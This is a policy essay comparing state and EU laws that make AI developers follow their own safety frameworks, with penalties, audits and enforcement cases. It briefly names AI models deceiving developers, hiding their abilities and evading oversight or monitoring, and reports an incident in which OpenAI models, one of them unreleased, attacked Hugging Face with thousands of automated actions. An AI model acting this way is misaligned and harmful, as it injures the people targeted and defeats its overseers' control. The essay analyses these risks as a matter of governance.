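Nuclear safety and public health offer models. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying accidents, so that countries do not have to argue about terms in an emergency, and international health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to a common set of scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and companies might post a bond that they would lose if they did not respond as planned.

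Nobody has tried this with AI, and every developer could easily end up filing the same reassuring pages, as the oil companies did with their spill plans. The bond is meant to prevent that, but somebody would have to decide, during an emergency or soon after, whether a company had met its own trigger. Joint exercises would cost less and could come first. The FDIC discovered in 2023 that staff may not know a procedure exists until they need it.

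## Laws that require AI developers to follow their own plans

Until 2026, an AI developer that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond criticism. California can now fine large developers that depart from their frameworks, New York will be able to from January 2027, and Illinois will add compulsory audits. Under these state laws, companies still write the frameworks they have to follow. The European Union relies on a code of practice, backed by a regulator that can order a model off the market.

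### California sets the pattern

California's Senate Bill 53 (*SB 53*) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must write, implement and publish a framework describing how it approaches a list of topics. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework or misleads the public about its compliance.

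Earlier Californian proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models, according to the law firm Steptoe. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late changes to SB 53. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Some kinds of incident would now count only if they caused harm. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

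The lower penalty makes it cheap to break a promise. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If keeping a promise meant delaying a product worth $2 million a day by 30 days, the delay would cost $60 million, while breaking the promise would cost $1 million plus any damage to the company's reputation.

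### New York's ten topics

New York passed its own law in 2025 and amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles ten topics, including:

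- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of model weights it has not released
- the risk that a model it uses internally will get round human oversight

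The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, as in California. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York assigns supervision to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

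The office can write rules and may require companies to submit their frameworks, which they otherwise only have to publish. But the Act gives it no power to approve a framework or send one back, so New York has no equivalent of the reviewers at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. It uses the same $500 million revenue test and the same penalties as New York's law, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that the law firm Latham & Watkins says has "no analog" in California or New York. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. The framework and audit duties take effect later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the audits start in 2028.

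The auditor checks whether a company complies with its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An audit should therefore make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but it does not strengthen the promise. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, has objected that this kind of auditing has no standard method, accredited practitioners or agreed rules of evidence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The industry has an interest in saying so, but the objection is reasonable, and the delay until 2028 leaves some time to deal with it.

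Auditors will also need to check each decision against the version of the developer's policy in force at the time. Anthropic, for example, published five versions in 2026.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, offers one way to meet these duties. A company may comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

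The safety chapter applies to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, they must send a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the law firm BCLP, the shortest deadlines for reporting incidents are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the code does not settle the criteria for reporting an incident, which Latham & Watkins says leaves providers some leeway.

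Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does not formally approve frameworks, but a provider with a weak one may have to defend it to an authority that can order its model recalled. No use of these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026.

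| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, in the bill before signing | Two to five days for the gravest cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Minimum content | A list of topics | Ten topics, "in detail" | Modelled on the other two states | Measurable tiers of risk |
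| Outside audit | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 | The AI Office can inspect the model |
| Publicity | Framework, reasons for changes and model reports | The same | Framework | Mostly confidential reports to the AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, not contractors | None in the Act | Employees | General EU whistleblower law |
| Can anyone reject a weak plan? | No | No, though the office can make rules | No | No approval stage, but the Commission can order changes or a recall |

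### Why a lawyer might advise promising less

The main objection to the American laws is that they reward weak frameworks. The argument has five steps:

1. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework.
2. The developer writes the framework and may change it.
3. No regulator can reject the framework for promising too little.
4. Each exact promise therefore adds a way to break the law, while a vague one adds almost none.
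5. A developer that wants to limit its legal risk will promise as little as the list of topics allows.

Suppose two companies run the same test on their filters against dangerous questions, and both filters stop 93% of attacks. If the first company promised to stop 95% and the second promised "appropriate" filters, only the first has broken the law, although the two products are equally safe. The first company's lawyers will therefore suggest the vaguer wording for next year.

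The first three steps follow from the statutes. The fourth is weaker because it includes only the legal cost of an exact promise. A company may also gain customers and recruits by committing itself clearly, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on such gains. If a promise has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the expected fine is at most $100,000, trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The low cap on penalties makes it cheap to break a promise, but it also gives a company less reason to avoid making one. Public lawsuits and lost contracts probably worry companies more than the fine.

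Vague wording may also create legal risk. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, a company could not count on ambiguous wording to protect it. But a court might instead resolve the ambiguity in favor of a company facing a penalty. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

### How far the safeguards answer the objection

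Minimum content rules prevent a company from leaving out a subject. METR found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve frameworks it compared in 2025. New York's rule would at least make the companies it covers explain how they define and assess such thresholds. But a company could cover the topic by saying that its experts weigh all the relevant evidence, without committing itself to any result. The European requirement for measurable tiers comes closer to something an outsider could test, though the company still picks the tiers.

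Audits could indirectly have the same effect. Accountants who certify something other than financial accounts are supposed to take the work only if they can judge it against measurable criteria. If Illinois's auditors adopted that rule, they would have to tell a company that "appropriate" safeguards cannot be audited. The company chooses and pays its auditors, and they would be selling reassurance if they instead accepted whatever its managers considered appropriate.

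Because the frameworks are public, researchers, journalists and rivals can compare them, which outsiders cannot do with the confidential parts of a living will. Publicity puts the most pressure on a company when it changes its framework. Under the California and New York laws, a company that replaces "95%" with "appropriate" has to publish both the new text and a reason for the change, and critics can compare the two versions. Publicity puts less pressure on a company whose framework was vague from the start.

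Whistleblowers can reveal what neither an auditor nor a reader would find, such as a test that managers dropped because a deadline was close. The California Legislature gave enhanced protection to employees who report AI safety violations, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes both protections and confidential reporting channels. In New York, employees have to rely on other laws or on their employer's policies, such as the one Anthropic publishes on reporting breaches of its framework and preventing retaliation. Whistleblowing is of limited help when a framework has few definite rules, because employees need a rule to point to.

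### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

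OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the model's safety report, where it had tried to clarify the rule. According to that report, the extra safeguards are required only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had that autonomy.

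OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it explained the rule in the same document that announced the product the rule applied to. If companies can settle unclear rules this way, the duty to justify changes will not cover many of the important ones, because companies can describe them as clarifications. No penalty appears to have followed.

### Hugging Face and the California lawsuit

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. After investigating, OpenAI attributed it to a combination of models, including one it had not released.

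This is close to the loss of control that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent, but the incident rules fit it poorly. California's late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under New York's definition, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally counts only on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also trigger a report if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company's computers could fall outside all of these categories. The UK's new incident rules for financial firms have a similar gap because they exclude near misses.

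California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to act. His office announced a formal investigation of the attack and then, at the end of September, served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then the US Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly examining OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

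On 15 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Deception and nuisance are much older legal grounds than SB 53. If the state wins on those grounds, developers will have reason to take more care, but the courts may still not have decided what counts as breaking a safety framework.

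The incident also changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53. The company had lobbied against the law in 2025, but in August 2026 it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### Have frameworks become vaguer?

If the objection is right, frameworks should have become less precise once the laws applied. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. That fits the prediction, but the company blamed competition, and it began publishing risk reports and more detailed goals at the same time. OpenAI's clarification made its rule more precise but less demanding, so a study that measured only precision would have counted it as an improvement.

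Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal obligations. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps separate documents for legal duties that go beyond it. If a state accused such a company of breaking its framework, a court might first have to decide which document the law covers. A developer could therefore promise more in its public policy than in the document it writes to comply with the law.

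Researchers could test the prediction fairly easily by scoring the 2026 and 2027 frameworks as Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 ones, then comparing companies above the $500 million line with those below it. If scores fell only among the covered companies, that would support the objection. With so few companies, the result would be suggestive at best, and no such comparison appears to have come out yet. The gap is more regrettable because California's choices in implementing SB 53 may matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that they will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

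### A proposal closer to bank review

At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei called for a federal law that would go well beyond the state ones. He set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower frontier development. According to Deutscher (2026), *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began developing a model or wanted to use one internally, and a federal agency or licensed auditor would check the work. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to try to steal the model's weights, and independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to verify the company's public statements.

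The government could also block training or release if a model reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety. That removes the third step of the objection, because someone other than the developer could decide that a plan was not good enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly proposed the same day that companies prove their safeguards before passing each new threshold.

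This is broadly how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC treat living wills. Their rejections of 2016 led banks to do work they would not otherwise have done, which suggests that the approach might also change what AI developers do. But the reviewers took many months over each plan, and a forced sale would have needed more than three years. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period, so a reviewer would have to decide within weeks. The agency would also have to compete with the companies to hire people who understand the models. And if the developer still wrote the thresholds, it could avoid a block by setting them high, as a bank can avoid having to remove obstacles by naming few of them.

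Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to follow their own plans. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have called for legislation, but the White House may resist it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

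### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but the many small firms that adapt models for business customers cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

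The arithmetic supports his argument. If an audit costs $5 million whatever the company's size, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 10% for one with $50 million. The state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their heaviest duties. Amodei's proposal could do the same, though a company just above the line would still pay a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as one with $50 billion. An exemption also carries a risk, because smaller models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

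Sacks also makes a claim about motive, which is harder to test. Large companies do gain when rules burden their rivals, but a power to block training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed it. Whether the law helped Anthropic would depend on who set the thresholds and how often the government used the power.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies. The EU's strict liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability avoids the problem of vague promises because a company has to pay for the harm it causes, whatever it wrote in its framework. It is weaker against catastrophes, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns. The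 company's owners would then not bear the full loss, just as a bank's owners do not when it fails.
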